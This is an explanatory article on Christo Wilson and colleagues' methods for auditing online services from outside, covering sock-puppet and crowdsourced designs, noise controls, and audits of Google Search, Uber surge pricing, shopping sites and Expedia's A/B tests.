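# Christo Wilson's methods for auditing algorithms from the outside

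## What an outside audit is and where Wilson's work began

An algorithm audit is a study in which researchers send chosen inputs to an algorithm and infer from its outputs how it behaves. They use audits on black boxes, systems whose code and data they cannot see. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, has worked on such studies with colleagues since 2012, often with a student in the lead. They have tested Google Search, Amazon, Uber, travel sites, résumé databases and other services, mostly without help from the companies. Collecting the outputs is fairly easy, but it is hard to decide whether a difference between two of them means anything.

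### Why test a service from outside

In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser published *The Filter Bubble*, a book about services that show people what an algorithm predicts they want and leave out other things that may matter to them. His examples came largely from web search. Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues retell one in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), the first of the Northeastern audits. During the Egyptian revolution, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests, while others got links to travel agencies and would have had no sign that anything was missing.

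A year later, Mattioli's *On Orbitz, Mac Users Steered to Pricier Hotels* (2012), a front-page report in the Wall Street Journal, revealed that the travel site Orbitz had begun to show Mac users different, and sometimes more expensive, hotels than Windows users. Orbitz had found that Mac users spent $20 to $30 more a night, when its average booking was around $100. When the Journal searched for two nights in Miami Beach, the hotels on the Mac's first page cost about 11 percent more overall than those on the PC's. For Baton Rouge the gap was 13 percent. Orbitz executives said that they never offered the same room to different people at different prices, and that anyone could sort the list by price. But the order still mattered a good deal, because 90 percent of customers booked from the first page of results and a quarter booked the top hotel, according to figures from Orbitz's chief executive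 in Verdict's *The Orbitz Controversy* (2012).

Orbitz later said that it had dropped the practice after a month. Hannak (2016) points out in her doctoral dissertation, *Personalization in Online Services*, that people outside the company lacked the tools to check. This lack of tools is the main reason for outside audits.

American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents across the United States used to book flights on many airlines. Its staff picked sorting rules that put American's own flights near the top, a practice they called "screen science". In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board tried a more direct remedy, ordering reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, recount this case but doubt that disclosure would do much good now. Companies treat their algorithms as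 trade secrets, and publishing them would help spammers. Reading the code might not reveal much anyway, because what a modern ranking program does depends on its data. Their example is Reddit, a discussion site that had published most of its ranking code. Expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did, and some resorted to feeding in data and watching what came out, which is close to an audit.

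### What two screens can and cannot show

Hannak and colleagues use searches for "pizza" as an example. A person in New York and a person in Boston get different restaurants because the search engine has guessed their locations from their internet addresses. This is personalization, a difference in results caused by something attached to the user's request, such as a login, cookie, browser type or internet address. If both people search at the same moment from the same Boston apartment, with identical laptops and no accounts, their eighth results may still differ, perhaps because one request went to a data center with a slightly older copy of the search index. This is noise, a difference unrelated to who is searching.

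Noise has several sources. Search engines update their indexes constantly, so the same search can return different results five minutes later. Different data centers can also return different results for the same query. Companies also run A/B tests, which are experiments that randomly show users different versions of a service.

The influence of one search on the next is harder to classify. When the Northeastern team searched from a Boston address for "hawaii" and then immediately for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, Google added results about Urban Outfitters in Hawaii. Hannak and colleagues count this "carry-over" as noise because it would distort a comparison of accounts. It could equally be called very short-lived personalization, and they come close to calling it that when they suggest it may be the only use Google was making of a person's history.

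So two friends who compare results on their phones learn very little. Any difference may be noise, or it may come from their location, browser, login or past searches, and they can't tell which. Matching results are not much better evidence. The Journal found no difference between Mac and PC in Las Vegas, Orlando, Philadelphia or Boston, so a tester who tried only those cities would have missed what Orbitz was doing. Even the Miami Beach figure is weaker than it looks, because Mattioli reports no comparison of one Mac with another, which would have shown how much results vary between identical computers. The story is convincing because Orbitz executives confirmed it.

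One person working alone can still catch some things. Sandvig and colleagues cite Benjamin Edelman, who found in 2010 that Google always put its own health service first for health-related keywords, despite its public statements that it did not hard-code such rules. Such a rule applies to everyone, so Edelman did not need to compare users. Personalization means that treatment varies from one person to another, so only many comparisons under controlled conditions can support a claim about it.

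### Invented users and recruited ones

The Northeastern audits draw on two sources of data. One is the sock-puppet account, a fake account or simulated user whose traits and history the researcher controls. An auditor can, for example, set up two accounts that differ only in stated gender, run the same search from both at the same moment, and attribute any difference beyond the noise to gender. No comparison of real people isolates a cause as cleanly. But a new account has almost no history. If a company bases its decisions on ten years of purchases, a sock puppet with a week of scripted browsing may never trigger them.

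The other source is crowdsourced measurement, which means collecting the results shown to recruited people on their own accounts or browsers. Because these people have real histories, their results show what the service actually delivers. But they differ from one another in many ways at once, so an auditor who finds that one of them sees higher prices usually cannot say why. Recruits are also seldom a fair sample of the public. In the 2013 study of Google, Hannak and colleagues used recruited users to measure how much personalization people were getting and sock puppets to look for its causes. The team divided the work the same way when it studied shopping sites the next year.

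### Where the method came from

The logic of an outside audit is older than the web. In a correspondence test, social scientists send employers résumés that show equal education and experience, but randomly assign each one the name "Emily" or "Lakisha". If the Emilys get more replies, the name is the only systematic explanation. In an in-person audit, hired testers apply for a job or a mortgage, or try to buy a car. Sandvig and colleagues consider this weaker evidence because two people always differ in more than their race or gender, and critics sometimes suspect that a tester who expects discrimination may help produce it. Sock-puppet accounts largely avoid both objections because they are run by a script, which has no expectations and which a researcher can copy exactly.

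Sandvig and colleagues credit the invention of the audit study to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute traces it to activist research of the 1940s and 1950s, when communities ran their own tests to draw attention to discrimination that no civil rights statute yet prohibited. They may disagree only about what counts as an audit. Both accounts link algorithm auditing to earlier tests for discrimination, as does a 2021 survey by Metaxa, Park and colleagues, also titled *Auditing Algorithms*, which Wilson coauthored.

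A housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, while an algorithm audit usually concerns one company. The auditor therefore has to build software for that company's site and can expect scrutiny from its lawyers. Courts have accepted the classic audit studies, as Urman and colleagues (2024) note, even though the people being tested never consented. But in 2014 Sandvig and colleagues had no such assurance about online audits, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, forbids unauthorized access to a computer, and website operators could largely define what they had authorized.

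A closer precedent is research on measuring online advertising. In *Challenges in Measuring Online Advertising Systems* (2010), Guha, Cheng and Francis wanted to learn how advertising networks used information about people. Because ads change so much from one page load to the next, a simple comparison of two users is nearly useless. They therefore proposed measures that remain reliable under heavy noise and listed the pitfalls they had met. Hannak and colleagues acknowledge borrowing some of their controls from this paper. They extended the work to search, where public knowledge was at stake as well as privacy, and added the pairing of invented accounts with real ones.

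The paper by Sandvig and colleagues came a year after the first Northeastern study, so it did not inspire Wilson's approach, but it gave the young field a vocabulary. It describes five designs:

- In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm itself and read it.
- A noninvasive user audit asks ordinary users what they saw, or has them share their searches and results. It leaves the platform undisturbed, but it involves no experiment, so causes are hard to establish, and people misremember.
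- For a scraping audit, a program sends a site repeated requests and saves the answers. This suits information that is public anyway, though it may breach the site's terms of service.
- A sock puppet audit has programs pose as users. It gives the most control, and it can reach subjects that real people would rather not discuss, such as poverty or HIV status.
- A crowdsourced audit replaces the programs with hired people, who carry out set tasks on the platform.

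Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design the most promising, mainly for legal reasons. The law might punish researchers for using programs that posed as people, but it seemed unlikely to punish them for hiring people to do the same tasks. They expected sock puppets to be unworkable in many important cases, but the Northeastern researchers continued to use them. Northeastern's crowdsourced measurement also differed slightly from the design Sandvig and colleagues described. In that design, hired testers could pretend to have an illness or a certain income. Northeastern's recruits were useful because they had their own accounts and histories, though the researchers chose the searches.

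### Wilson, his colleagues and their grants

Before he turned to auditing, which can involve creating fake accounts, Wilson worked on detecting them. He took his doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, under Ben Y. Zhao, with a thesis called *Battling Spam and Sybils on the Social Web* (2012). A Sybil is a fake account on a social network. Wilson and his coauthors measured how people behaved on Facebook and on Renren, a large Chinese network, and used the measurements to identify accounts that behaved oddly. Renren gave them data on known fakes, and the detector they built from it had caught and banned millions of accounts by the time Wilson submitted the thesis. Earlier researchers had designed detectors on the assumption that fake accounts cluster together, but Wilson and his coauthors found that the fakes on Renren mixed in among ordinary users.

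Some of this experience looks transferable to auditing, although Renren had opened its records to the researchers and Google never did. People who have studied how platforms spot fakes know what a plausible fake needs. In the Google study, the team gave each invented account its own name and profile picture and read its welcome emails to lower the risk of detection. Wilson had also worked with recruited people before. For *Social Turing Tests* (2013), he and his coauthors ran a large study of how well people could tell fake profiles from real ones.

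Wilson joined Northeastern as an assistant professor in 2012, and the Google experiments ran that fall. Two colleagues there worked with him from the start: Alan Mislove, a computer scientist, and David Lazer, a political scientist who studies online behavior. Anikó Hannák, first author of the 2013 paper, was Mislove's doctoral student. Wilson sat on her committee, and she thanks him in her dissertation for helping with its studies. His own students led much of the later work. Le Chen wrote a thesis on algorithms in online marketplaces, Shan Jiang worked on ride services among other things, and Ronald Robertson, whom Lazer co-advised, studied partisanship in web search. Wilson and Hannák have jointly advised Desheng Hu since 2017. Two undergraduates were also first authors, Chloe Kliman-Silver on the location study and Gary Soeller on the online maps study. Sandvig and his colleague Karrie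 Karahalios were coauthors on the maps paper.

The 2013 study used existing grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's funder of basic research, and an education grant from Amazon's cloud business. Money meant for auditing came later. Wilson's curriculum vitae lists a $727,000 NSF grant for 2014–2018, which he led with Mislove and Lazer. Northeastern University's *Towards Transparency of Personalization on the Web* sets out the project's plan to look for personalization on mobile devices and shopping sites, in political content, and in financial and health information that might vary with a person's location or social position.

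The second grant, $535,000 for 2016–2022, went to Wilson alone. It was a CAREER award, which the NSF gives to junior faculty, and its subject was auditing methods. The abstract, Northeastern University's *Towards Methodologies and Tools for Conducting Algorithm Audits*, defines an audit as the use of controlled experiments to find out how a system functions and whether it may cause harm. This definition covers much more than personalization, since a ranking can treat women unfairly while showing every recruiter the same list. Wilson proposed to study online markets, hiring websites and financial services, and to build tools that regulators and other researchers could use. The first two areas produced several papers. The third seems to have gone less well, because the group's catalog of projects, Northeastern University's *Auditing Algorithms @ Northeastern*, has no audit of a lender or a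 credit-scoring company.

The table lists the main systems that Wilson and his coauthors studied from outside, with the year of publication.

| Year | System | First author | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Google Search | Hannák | Sock-puppet accounts and crowdsourced measurement |
| 2014 | 16 shopping and travel sites | Hannák | Sock-puppet accounts and crowdsourced measurement |
| 2015 | Google Search, by location | Kliman-Silver | Automated searches with simulated GPS positions |
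| 2015 | Uber's surge pricing | Le Chen | Sock-puppet accounts |
| 2016 | Amazon Marketplace | Le Chen | Scraping of product pages |
| 2016 | Borders on online maps | Soeller | Automated requests as if from different countries |
| 2017 | TaskRabbit and Fiverr (freelance work) | Hannák | Scraping of worker profiles and search results |
| 2018 | Three résumé search engines | Le Chen | Automated searches in the role of a recruiter |
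| 2018 | Uber, Lyft and taxis | Jiang | Simulated riders and taxi records |
| 2018 | Google Search, political queries | Robertson | Crowdsourced measurement |
| 2019 | Google Search snippets | Hu | Automated searches |
| 2023 | Google Search, partisan news | Robertson | Crowdsourced measurement |
| 2026 | Google's AI Overviews and featured snippets | Hu | Automated searches |

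## Comparing controlled accounts and subtracting the noise

Several of Northeastern's later audits follow the pattern of the 2013 Google study. Hannak and colleagues published a longer version of the study in 2017, which added DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, and Microsoft's Bing. They ran all the experiments in fall 2012 and spring 2013, so the findings are old, but the design is still a good introduction to the method.

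### One trait, several accounts

Each experiment tested a single trait. For gender, the team opened one Google account for each option on the sign-up form ("male", "female" and "other"). They then opened a fourth account, the duplicate control, and set it up exactly like the female one. Any difference between the results of these two accounts must be noise. A trait with x possible values therefore takes x + 1 accounts.

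Everything else stayed the same. Unless an experiment required otherwise, the user was a 27-year-old woman using Chrome on Windows 7. Each account had its own copy of PhantomJS, a browser that a program can operate. PhantomJS runs a page's scripts and keeps cookies, so it behaves much more like a person's browser than a bare page request does.

Every day each account ran the same 120 searches, and the program saved the first page of results. This lasted seven days in the 2013 paper and up to 30 in the longer version. The searches were in 12 groups of ten, on subjects such as politics, gadgets, travel and health. Most of the searches came from Google's list of popular searches for 2011, because the team wanted terms that real people used. They avoided searches for a particular website, which have a single right answer and leave little to personalize.

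The team then compared the two female accounts to measure the noise floor, the rate at which results differ between duplicate accounts. They also compared the "male" and "other" accounts with the control to see whether results differed more often than this when gender differed.

### What each control removes

A duplicate measures noise but doesn't reduce it, and noise makes small effects hard to detect, so the team took five other precautions.

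Wilson and his colleagues searched through Google's web page instead of the programming interface for software developers, because the two sometimes return different results. All the accounts searched for the same term at the same moment, so an update to the index would affect them all alike. The team also edited a file on its computer to send every search to one fixed Google address, so that differences between data centers would not affect the results. To keep Google from placing the accounts in different cities, they sent the searches from internet addresses in the same block of 256.

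The last precaution was an 11-minute wait between searches, to prevent carry-over from one search to the next. To choose the interval, the team searched for "test" in one browser, waited, and then searched for "touring". In another browser they searched only for "touring". When the wait was under ten minutes, the two "touring" pages shared on average only seven of their ten results, because Google had added pages about Turing tests. After ten minutes the effect disappeared. Other pairs of terms gave similar results, and Bing and DuckDuckGo showed no carry-over. At 11-minute intervals, 120 searches take 22 hours.

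These controls don't remove all the noise. Nobody outside Google can switch off its A/B tests, for example, so the duplicate measures the noise that remains.

### Putting a number on the difference

Two pages can differ in which results they contain or in the order of those results, so the team used two measures. The Jaccard index, which measures the first kind of difference, is the number of results the pages share divided by the number of distinct results across both pages. If two identical ten-result pages have one result replaced on one of them, they share nine of 11 distinct results, and the index falls from 1 to 9/11, or about 0.82.

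Kendall's tau measures how closely two pages agree on the order of their results. Ten results form 45 pairs, and a pair is in agreement if both pages rank the same result higher. Tau is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by 45. If two neighbors swap places, 44 pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is 43/45, or about 0.96. If the top result drops to the bottom, nine pairs disagree and tau falls to 27/45, or 0.6.

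In a side experiment, Hannak and colleagues ran the 120 searches for a week on two identical browsers with no history. The average Jaccard index was 0.998, so the two browsers almost always got the same results. But tau averaged 0.88, meaning that nearly three of the 45 pairs of results on a ten-item page were in a different order. An auditor who treated any change in order as personalization would often have found it between these two browsers, which Google had no reason to treat differently.

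Suppose, to use invented numbers, that duplicate accounts differ in 10 percent of positions on the page, while accounts of different gender differ in 22 percent. The extra 12 percentage points are attributable to gender. This supports a claim about the overall rate but not about any single result. If the male account has a different link in fourth place, nobody can tell whether gender put it there, because noise alone causes some such differences. The 12 points also slightly underestimate the effect of gender, because noise sometimes changes a position that gender would have changed anyway. If the two act independently, gender alone would change about 13 percent of positions.

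A single duplicate can still give a misleading result. Suppose a company permanently assigns each account to one version of an A/B test. The two identical accounts may end up in the same version by chance and match each other, while a test account in the other version differs from them every day. That difference would look like an effect of the trait. More duplicates would help, and so would repeating the experiment with new accounts. Testing many values of one trait also helps, because a real effect should then appear in more than one account.

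### What changed the results in 2012 and 2013

Only two traits made a measurable difference on either Google or Bing: whether the user was logged in or kept cookies, and where the request came from.

| Trait | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Login and cookies | Same results in a different order | Different results and order |
| Location, from the internet address | Different results and order | Different results and order |
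| Browser and operating system | Nothing above noise | Nothing above noise |
| Age and gender in the profile | Nothing above noise | Nothing above noise |
| Zip code in the profile | Not tested | Nothing above noise |
| Simulated searches and clicks | Nothing above noise | Nothing above noise |
| Simulated web browsing | Nothing above noise | Not tested |

DuckDuckGo, which has no accounts, gave essentially identical results whatever the browser or location, as its policy promised. This was a useful check on the method, because finding personalization there too would most likely have meant the experiment was faulty.

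For the location test, the team sent searches through computers in ten US states, with two duplicate accounts in Massachusetts as the control. Results from every other state they plotted differed clearly from the control. A search for "pier one", a home furnishing store, gave the California account a local news story about a store opening, while the Massachusetts account got a map and a list of nearby stores.

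The average Jaccard index between locations was 0.91 on Google and 0.87 on Bing. If every page differed by one result, the average would be 0.82. An average of 0.91 would result if about half the pages differed by one result and the other half were the same. By the same calculation, about seven in ten Bing pages differed. Hannak and colleagues therefore overstate the difference on Google when they write that pages from different places "generally differ by one result".

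The 2017 version compares the order of results using average "Kendall's tau" values of 2.12 for Google and 1.94 for Bing, which must be wrong because tau cannot exceed 1. In the 2013 paper, Hannak and colleagues report the same 2.12 as an edit distance, the number of results one must insert, delete, substitute or swap to turn one page into the other. It looks as though they changed the measure for the longer version and kept the old number. The Bing figure has no counterpart in 2013 but is presumably an edit distance too. Both values are plausible as edit distances, but edit distance also counts replaced results, so it does not measure order alone.

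The 2013 paper also compares each account's results with the same account's results a day later. The average Jaccard index was 0.9 and the average edit distance was 3, so waiting a day changed a page at least as much as moving to another state. If the team had searched from Massachusetts on Monday and from California on Tuesday, it could not have separated the effect of location from the effect of time.

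When the team rented 22 machines in an Amazon data center in Virginia, nine of them received British results, whichever Google account was in use. All nine had internet addresses in the same block. The researchers suspected that Google's location database was wrong, and they stopped using Amazon's machines.

### Why the simulated histories are weak evidence

The researchers were surprised to find no effect of history, because Google had said in 2011 that it used past searches to personalize results. To build the histories, they used lists from Quantcast, a web analytics firm, of the sites that people of a given age, income, education or ethnicity visited more than average. The team assigned each of 20 accounts to one of these groups. Every day the account searched for the names of 100 sites popular with its group and then ran the standard 120 searches. In a second version the accounts also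 clicked on the matching results. In a third they browsed 50 sites a day, all of which carried Google's tracking cookies. After 30 days the accounts got nearly the same results as accounts with no history.

In case these histories were too varied to give a clear signal, the team tried a simpler one. It gave each of ten accounts a favorite news site. Each account ran 24 news searches a day and clicked on its favorite whenever the site appeared in the top ten. After a month, the favorite ranked no higher on average than it did for an account that never clicked. This is the best of the history tests, and it makes it unlikely that a month of clicking on a news site raised its ranking.

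The result for simulated histories is much weaker evidence about people who have used Google for years. These histories were mostly lists of sites favored by a demographic group. Google might have ignored them as too short or too odd, or used them only for searches outside the 120 tested. Hannak and colleagues write that they can identify personalization where it occurs but "cannot claim the absence of personalization". The result for stated age and gender applies somewhat better to real people, because these entries are the same in a fake profile as in a real one.

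Google later told the broadcaster CNBC that it personalized results only by location or the immediate context of a previous search, according to Search Engine Land's *Google admits it’s using very limited personalization in search results*. This fits the experiments and the researchers' guess that Google used history only for carry-over, though it is the company's own account of its system at a later date.

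### A closer look at location

Two years after the first study, Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues asked in *Location, Location, Location* how far a person has to move before Google's results change. They supplied false GPS coordinates to the mobile version of Google Search, which reads the phone's position. To check that this worked, they searched from 50 computers around the country with the same coordinates, and 94 percent of the results were identical.

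They then ran 240 searches from 59 places: 22 states, 22 counties in Ohio and 15 voting districts in one of those counties. (The paper also gives the number of places as 66 and 75, but the groups add up to 59.) They sent each search twice at the same moment from each place. For local searches such as "school" or "airport", between 18 and 34 percent of results depended on location, and the differences grew with distance. For politicians and controversial subjects such as abortion, the differences barely exceeded the noise. The paper therefore gives little support to the fear that people in different places get different political information from Google.

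The local searches were also very noisy. Two identical requests for "school" often returned different pages, even though the requests gave Google an exact location for the user. Results for brand names such as "Starbucks" varied less. The team had seen little of this noise in the earlier study, so an auditor has to measure the noise floor again for each set of searches.

### Forty-three copies of the Uber app

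Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015), in *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, applied the same logic to a service where the important trait is the customer's location. When demand is high, Uber multiplies its fares by a surge multiplier. Every five seconds the customer's app sends its position to Uber, and Uber sends back the eight nearest cars, the expected wait and the multiplier. The researchers wrote a program that imitated the app and ran 43 copies, each sending a position they had chosen.

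They began by putting all 43 apps in the same spot for an hour, repeating the test over several days at random places in Manhattan and San Francisco. All 43 received exactly the same cars, waits and multipliers, so at that time there was no noise to subtract. The trials also tested whether 43 apparent customers would themselves drive up the price. In quiet neighborhoods at four in the morning, the multiplier stayed at 1 for the whole hour. Chen and Wilson report in *Observing Algorithmic Marketplaces In-the-Wild*, a 2017 summary of the work, that they repeated this many times without ever causing a surge. Even at busy times, midtown Manhattan had only about 100 rides an hour, so 43 extra people looking at the app should have had a visible effect if Uber counted them.

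Next the researchers had to decide how far apart to place the apps. Each app shows only eight cars, so wide gaps would miss some cars, while narrow gaps would leave many apps showing the same ones. They started four apps at one point and moved them apart until no car appeared in all four. This gave an average range of 247 meters in midtown Manhattan and 387 meters in downtown San Francisco. They set the radius a little lower, at 200 and 350 meters, and spread the 43 apps in a grid over each area for two weeks in April and early May 2015.

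Uber did not publish how many cars it had, so the researchers tested the grid on New York taxis, using the city's published records of every taxi ride in 2013. They built a simulator that replayed the rides and, like Uber, revealed only the eight nearest cars to any point. Taxis are packed more closely than Uber cars, so the researchers needed 172 virtual apps to cover midtown. These detected 97 percent of the taxis and 95 percent of their disappearances, which usually meant that a passenger had taken the taxi. The test is good evidence that the grid can count cars, but it cannot show why an Uber car disappears. The driver may have accepted a ride or logged off, so Chen and colleagues treat their figures for demand as an upper limit.

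### A five-minute clock and a bug

The grid showed that Uber divided each city into areas and gave each its own surge multiplier, updated every five minutes. In February 2015, 90 percent of surges lasted a multiple of five minutes. Between 10 and 20 percent of the time, a customer near Times Square could have paid less by walking to the next area while the car was on its way.

The pattern changed in April, when about 40 percent of surges in the app seemed to last less than a minute. The multiplier would jump back to its value from the previous five minutes, usually a lower one, and return after 20 or 30 seconds. About nine in ten of these jumps affected only one of the 43 apps, and none affected more than five at once. A person with one phone would have seen only a brief price change, but the researchers could compare apps in the same area and see that customers were getting different prices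 at the same time. When they told Uber in August, its engineers found a bug that was sending out-of-date multipliers to random customers.

The bug never appeared in the official programming interface, so an audit that relied on that interface would have missed it. This is a good argument for measuring what customers see, as the Google study did. The bug also shows that a control can go out of date, since every app received the same data in the trials of winter 2013–14 but no longer did by April 2015.

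The researchers' conclusions about drivers are less secure. Uber says that surge prices draw more drivers to busy areas. Chen and Wilson report that drivers were 13 percent less likely to enter an area while it was surging, and that 14 percent more left it. The original paper's results are more mixed, with more cars entering during surges in three of the six areas studied and fewer in the other three. In ProPublica's *Uber Surge Pricing May Not Lead to a Surge in Drivers*, Uber replied that the study used "extremely limited, public data" and that its own analysis showed the opposite. The researchers controlled where they put their apps but not when prices rose, so, as they acknowledge, something like heavy traffic might push up the price and keep drivers away at the same time.

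Chen and colleagues tried to avoid harming anyone. They never requested a ride, and drivers could not see the fake customers. They collected no personal information, and the head of the university's ethics board decided that the study did not need a formal review. Uber had millions of users, and the study added the load of only 43 more. The researchers left out Lyft, Uber's main rival, because it showed its raised prices only after a customer had requested a ride. They also decided against using Uber's driver app because they would have had to agree in writing not to collect data from it. Uber's terms of service also limited what they could share. The project's website offers the maps of surge areas to anyone, but researchers have to ask Wilson for a portion of the data.

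## Measuring what real users are shown

The Northeastern team needed real users' results pages to find out how much Google personalized results for people with years of history on the site. It also needed to compare each page with the results that a user with no history would have got at the same moment.

### A server between the user and Google

Hannak and colleagues recruited 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them $2 each. The recruits set their browsers to send their traffic through a proxy, a server that passes requests on to their destination. They then opened a web page whose script ran 80 searches for them. Each search took four steps:

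1. The recruit's browser sent the query to the proxy, along with its usual cookies and login.
2. The proxy passed the query on to Google or Bing.
3. At the same moment, the proxy started the same search in two scripted browsers, each logged in to a new account with almost no history.
4. The proxy saved all three pages.

The difference between the two new accounts' results measures the noise, and any larger difference between the recruit's results and a new account's counts as personalization. On Google, results were 11.7 percentage points more likely to differ between the recruit and a new account than between the two new accounts. On Bing, they were 15.8 points more likely to differ. Both figures are averages over the whole page, and the top results varied less than those lower down.

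Searches for the clothing chains "gap" and "hollister" were the most personalized on Google but among the least personalized on Bing. Medical questions such as "what is gout" varied little on Google. The researchers read through the most personalized Google pages and found that most of the differences came from location, with recruits seeing different branches of the same store. Google could not have inferred the recruits' locations from their internet addresses, because every request came from the proxy's address. It presumably used their accounts or cookies, something the researchers could not have learned from the simulated accounts.

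The design had a weakness on Google. The encrypted version of Google Search rejected requests from proxies because a proxy could be an eavesdropper, so recruits had to use the unencrypted version, where Google had turned off some kinds of personalization. The new accounts used the encrypted version. The week-long side experiment tested how much this difference mattered, using two identical browsers with encryption and a third without it. The average Jaccard index was 0.95 between encrypted and unencrypted pages, compared with 0.998 between pages from the identical pair. Tau was 0.79, compared with 0.88 for the identical pair.

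Encryption replaced a result on roughly one page in four, whereas noise hardly affected which results appeared. Hannak and colleagues conclude that noise changed the results more than encryption did, but this is true only of the order of the results. Subtracting the noise floor doesn't remove the effect of encryption, because both new accounts used it, so some of the 11.7 points may have nothing to do with the recruits. The personalization that Google had turned off would push the figure the other way, and the data can't show which error is larger. The Bing measurements did not have this problem.

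The recruits also had to be willing and able to route their browsers through a proxy, which Internet Explorer users complained was hard to set up. They came from 43 states but were younger than the general public.

### Prices on 16 sites

In spring 2014 the team used the same design on shopping sites, where personalization could cost people money. *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (Hannak, Soeller and colleagues) covered ten large retailers, including Walmart, Sears and Home Depot, and six travel sites. The team left out Amazon because so many other merchants sell through it. They paid 300 people $1 each to take part, 100 for retail goods, 100 for hotels and 100 for rental cars. Each person's browser ran 20 searches on every site in its group. The proxy repeated each search in two clean browsers, this time with no accounts or cookies.

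The researchers were looking for price discrimination and price steering. Price discrimination means showing people different prices for the same product, as with student discounts. It is generally legal in the United States. Price steering means changing the order of products so that some people see more expensive ones first. Orbitz did this when it showed Mac users costlier hotels.

Price discrimination is easy to measure by comparing prices product by product. For steering, the team adapted normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which search engineers use to measure how close a ranking comes to an ideal one. Engineers normally weight each result by its relevance. Hannak and colleagues used its price instead, so their "ideal" page lists the most expensive products first. For a page of k products with prices p₁ to pₖ, the formula is:

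DCG = p₁ + p₂/log₂2 + p₃/log₂3 + … + pₖ/log₂k

The nDCG is this total divided by the total for the most expensive possible page. Suppose a search finds three hotels, at $300, $200 and $100. With the most expensive first, the total is 300 + 200 + 63 = 563. With the cheapest first, it is 100 + 200 + 189 = 489, and the nDCG is 489/563, or about 0.87. A recruit whose page scores higher than a clean browser's is seeing more expensive products nearer the top. But log₂2 is 1, so first and second place have the same weight. Swapping the top two hotels therefore doesn't change the score, even though a quarter of Orbitz's customers booked the top one.

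Hannak and colleagues found personalization on four retailers and five travel sites, though they count eight sites, not nine, in their introduction. Newegg, Sears, Walmart and Priceline showed recruits results in a noticeably different order. The order was related to price only at Sears, where recruits saw cheaper products near the top. Most sites showed different prices for fewer than 0.5 percent of products, but the rate was higher at Home Depot, Sears and many of the travel sites. When prices differed, recruits saw higher prices on average, sometimes by hundreds of dollars. One recruit saw a hotel priced at $633 when both clean browsers showed $565.

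### Looking for the cause with fake accounts

Depending on the site, between 2 and 12 percent of recruits saw the most altered prices, and the team tried to find out what set these people apart. Their browsers, operating systems and locations were not unusual, though the finding about location means little because every request reached the sites from Boston. Their cookies didn't help, since a cookie is usually a random string that only the site can interpret. Many of these people saw altered results on several sites, so they probably had something in common, but the recruits differed in too many ways for the team to tell what it was.

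The researchers therefore created fake accounts and varied one thing at a time: login, browser, operating system, past clicks or past purchases. They built purchase histories by reserving hotel rooms payable on arrival and rental cars that needed no deposit. Every night for a week, they used one account on each site to book the most expensive option and another to book the cheapest. The hotel rooms averaged $329 and $108 a night, respectively. They used two more accounts only to click on the most expensive and cheapest options, and did nothing with another two. They reserved at most one room in any hotel, at least a month ahead, and canceled everything afterward.

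| Site | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets and Orbitz | Logging in | About 5% of hotels had different prices, $12 lower on average |
| Travelocity | Safari on an Apple mobile device | About 5% of hotels were cheaper, by about $15 |
| Home Depot | Mobile browser | More expensive products near the top; on Android, about 6% of prices also differed, by 41 cents on average |
| Priceline | Clicking on or booking cheap hotels | A very different order, unrelated to price |

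Cheaptickets and Orbitz, which belonged to the same company, openly labeled their lower prices "Members Only", so finding them was a useful check on the method. Travelocity had no such label. Home Depot sent phones a differently built page, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain the results for Home Depot. They drew more than 360 graphs, and most showed nothing. With so many comparisons, a few differences would appear by chance, but the ones in the table lasted for weeks.

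The tests with fake accounts still did not show why the recruits had seen higher prices than the clean browsers. Members and Apple users got discounts, not higher prices. None of the recruits used a phone, and no fake account triggered any personalization of rental cars. The cause of the study's most alarming result, price differences of hundreds of dollars, is therefore unknown.

### The A/B test at Expedia

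Expedia and Hotels.com, also a single company, at first looked very noisy. In the test of operating systems, the results for two supposedly identical Windows 7 users had a Jaccard index of only 0.4. Yet one of those users' results perfectly matched those of a simulated Internet Explorer user from a different test, day after day. Ordinary noise would not produce such a stable match. The researchers then compared all 12 simulated users and found that the users fell into three groups.

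Wilson and his colleagues suspected that Expedia was randomly assigning visitors to versions of an A/B test and recording the assignment in a cookie. If so, a user who deleted all cookies after every request should keep changing groups. One simulated user was already doing this, and 62 percent of its pages matched the first group, 21 percent the second, 9 percent the third and 7 percent none. Users who kept their cookies stayed in one group for weeks, until Expedia reshuffled them on April 21.

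The first two groups had higher nDCG scores, so their users saw more expensive hotels near the top. Hannak and colleagues describe this as steering "a subset of users" to expensive hotels. But by their own count, 83 percent of the pages sent to the user without cookies came from those two groups, so one could equally say that a minority saw cheaper hotels. The group assignment didn't depend on who the user was, which makes it noise, but a customer could stay in the same group for weeks. In the experiment with recruits, the two clean browsers were rarely in the same group, so the team could draw no conclusion about how these two sites ranked hotels for real people.

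The researchers sent a draft to the six companies involved, and two replied. Orbitz confirmed the member discounts but objected to the description of price discrimination as "anti-consumer", which the researchers removed. On the phone, two Expedia executives confirmed the A/B tests but denied that the company varied its rental car prices. According to Northeastern University's page on the project, the team rechecked its data and again found that recruits saw altered car prices significantly more often than the clean browsers did. Outsiders can't settle this dispute because the evidence comes entirely from the recruits' data, which the team withheld to protect their privacy.

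### Reading the page inside the browser

A browser extension avoids the trouble with encryption because it reads the page after the browser has decrypted it. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, used one in the weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. They recruited 187 people. Each person's browser opened a standard Chrome window and an incognito window, which does not send the user's existing cookies, and the extension ran the same searches in both at once. It started from 21 terms, such as "Donald Trump" and "Russia", and added the four searches that Google suggested for each. This gave 15,337 pairs of pages.

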